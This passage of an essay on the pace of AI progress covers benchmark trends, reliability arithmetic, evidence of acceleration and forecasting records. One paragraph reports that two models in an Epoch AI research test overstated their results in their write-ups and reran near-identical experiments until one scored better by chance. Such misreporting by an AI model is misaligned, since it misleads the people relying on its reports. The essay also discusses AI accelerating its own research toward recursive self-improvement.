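The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent matched or exceeded the human professional's work on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. The same announcement gave about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, so there was at least one large step between 2.5% and 41.3%.

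AI also produced surprising results in mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers by almost the same formula. Computers can find the determinant quickly even for large tables. The theorem is that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

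Proving a theorem is all or nothing, since a proof that is 95% complete does not establish the theorem. A count of only the famous problems solved by AI would have stayed at zero for years and then risen to several within weeks. But two companies released proofs of the same theorem on the same day, which suggests that neither depended on a secret idea the other lacked.

### How steady gains can look sudden

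Suppose a task has 20 steps and an AI system must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes the task only 1% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. The improvement from 95% to 99% looks small on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles how often the system finishes the whole task.

In the table below, the error rate per step halves from each row to the next:

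| Success on one step | Success on all 20 steps | Task length with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 97.5% | 60% | 27 steps |
| 98.75% | 78% | 55 steps |

The middle column rises abruptly and then flattens, while the right-hand column doubles each time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks a measure similar to the right-hand column. It times people on tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about three hours for GPT-5 (2025), a 5,400-fold increase, or roughly one doubling every six months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

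The same arithmetic offers a rough test of whether the Remote Labor Index jumped. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same at every step, then:

chance of success = 2^(−*L*/*h*)

Here *L* is the length of the task and *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time. *L* is about 5.3 times *h* at a score of 2.5% and about 1.3 times *h* at a score of 41.3%. The projects did not get shorter, so *h* must have grown about fourfold in 13 months, doubling about every six months. By this measure, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is close to what the trend since GPT-2 would have produced, rather than a jump.

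In October 2025, a forecaster could have used this calculation to predict about 44% for November 2026 with a doubling time of six months, or about 68% with four months. But she would have been relying on a crude model. Real projects vary in length, agents can sometimes repair their mistakes, and some projects, however short, need a skill that the agent doesn't have.

ARC-AGI-3 fits the older trend less well. Going from 1% to 70.3% in eight months would mean a doubling about every two months, which is much faster. The formula is a worse match for this benchmark because the score also depends on how few actions a system needs, but this still looks like a real burst of progress on that kind of puzzle. In another example, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs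 at the basic difficulty. Each run is a long series of choices, so a player who makes slightly fewer bad ones can win far more often.

### Has the trend itself broken?

Most AI tests are useful for only a short time, because models soon score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) addresses this by using the overlaps between tests to place models and tests on one scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

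In April 2024, the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR's task lengths began to grow 40% faster in October. The speedup came at about the same time as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

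Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speedup. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on these problems, and there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed a speedup consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so other kinds of work may have improved less.

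According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch's index, which was rising by a little over half a point a month before 2024, the 22-point gain equals about three years of progress at the earlier rate. The models came out eleven months apart, so o3 was a little over two years ahead of the earlier trend, a jump close in size to AlexNet's. Faster progress followed, as it did after several of the jumps that AI Impacts studied.

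The evidence for a second break, in 2026, is mixed. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. In nine months at the new rate, the loss fell by as much as it would have in more than five years at the old one. That puts OpenAI four or five years ahead of its earlier trend, which is less than the ten years AI Impacts required before it counted a jump.

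There is an ordinary explanation for the timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained the benefits of two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. A measurement error is also possible. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected one, and OpenAI acknowledged testing its models on only a small amount of text.

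Broader measures show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar METR index broke from its trend when the loss did. In Epoch's published scores, the record rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to about 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and two models scored slightly above 166 in October 2026. Progress was therefore about one point a month both before and after the supposed break.

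METR's researchers tentatively attributed the mismatch to differences in how well models use a long answer to work something out. A model can improve at this without getting better at predicting text, or get better at predicting text without improving at this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. The loss for Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than for OpenAI's. When OpenAI released its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Even a smooth loss curve would not have let anyone predict when AI would start proving famous theorems.

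A third piece of evidence is METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic, conducted inside the company and summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI doing AI research. If so, AI has begun to speed up its own development, a process that both sides of the takeoff debate expect to end in very fast progress.

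Outsiders cannot reliably check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offered a simpler account. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Progress among the world's best models sped up only once, because Anthropic was catching up with a change that OpenAI had already made. The AI assistants of 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with the first speedup, so perhaps assistants do not explain the second one either. Anthropic's speedup would then be the same paradigm shift arriving late. Anthropic's unpublished data might settle the matter.

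Todd had considered similar possibilities earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic might have been catching up, or it might have trained one unusually large model, which would bring future progress forward without raising the long-run rate. Todd also considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive, but did not think it had.

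### Where the gains came from

AI improves because developers use more computing power and because they find ways to get more out of it, which is usually called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched three years later with less than 5 × 10²³.

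Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most recent gains had come from algorithmic progress, and that developers had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders usually assumed. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run experiments.

His account complicates Kokotajlo's comparison of computing power to airplane engine power. If progress comes mostly from better methods, a forecaster who watches only the size of training runs could be wrong, much as someone who compared only engines in 1903 would have expected Langley to fly before the Wright brothers.

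Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold progress a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with an older estimate of threefold. A reader objected in the comments that the high figure depends on two or three models whose makers had used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later models, the reader argued, could match those with much less computing power without being much better than the most efficient models of the time.

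Much of the progress has also been gradual. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public data and public designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year. The tests covered only pretraining, on models far smaller than commercial ones, and Patel and Han warn that the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants had cut the training time fifteenfold by 2025 through 21 separate improvements, each of which increased speed by about 14% on average.

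AI progress since 2012 has come from a few changes of approach and a very large number of small improvements. The transformer and reasoning models probably count as paradigm shifts, or at least as large steps towards one, but both grew out of methods already in use, and neither put its inventors many years ahead of everyone else. This record doesn't rule out the kind of shift that Byrnes expects, to a brain-like method not closely based on language models, but it shows that AI can go from labelling photographs to proving old conjectures without such a shift.

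In late 2026, AI systems did not yet seem able to produce such shifts themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method. The standard for comparison was a method in which an AI teaches itself from its past mistakes, which people had published too recently for either model to have seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

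GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after accounting for the slowdown in training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which were probably trained on the human paper, still did not fully match its result.

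This result suggests that people were still supplying the ideas. It is consistent with METR's view that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, because a model that cannot come up with a new method can still write the code and run the experiments for someone who can. According to Newsroom America, METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

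The effect on the economy has also been slower than the test scores suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons, including that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. When Epoch graded models on its staff's work by the standards it applies to people, the two best models scored 65%.

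### The forecasters' record

In their best-known recent mistakes, AI forecasters underestimated progress. *If Anyone Builds It* cites superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of the first general AI was 2049 as of 2021. It moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023.

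The movement on Metaculus is stronger evidence than the Olympiad forecast, which is only one miss. New evidence should move good forecasters' estimates in both directions, so two large moves in the same direction suggest that the first estimate was too late.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had also made predictions about the Olympiad in late 2021. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Both thought it unlikely, but the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. That is some evidence for his view, but far less than the factor of 19 needed to move someone from 5% to 50% on a sudden takeoff.

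People have also expected too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three authors, thought that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years. He advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but hospitals still employ them. In 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" even though his company's models were improving quickly.

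Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, offers an explanation for the underestimates. He argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do a little, but badly for tasks it cannot do at all, because they have no trend to extrapolate. His example is a table of what AI could and could not do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It does not mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, all of which had become central to AI by 2025.

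For such tasks Erdil would start from the human brain, as Kokotajlo started from the bird. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life. AI developers had already used more than that in training, but they lacked a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil supposed that finding one might take as little computation as they had already used, which was at most about 10³⁰ operations, or as much as 10⁴⁵, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. He treated each power of ten in that range as equally likely. If total computation grew a thousandfold by 2030, developers would cover three of the fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

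The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit, which is little more than a guess. Lowering it to 10³⁶ would raise the 20% to 50%. Erdil thought the true chance was higher than his 10%, because developers can make up for a worse learning method with more computation.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups answered in April and May, before the year's largest gains on ARC-AGI-3. The dates may prove much too late, but they are easier to defend than they look because the milestone covers every such occupation. An AI that does nearly all office work better than people would still miss it if it fell short in one profession.
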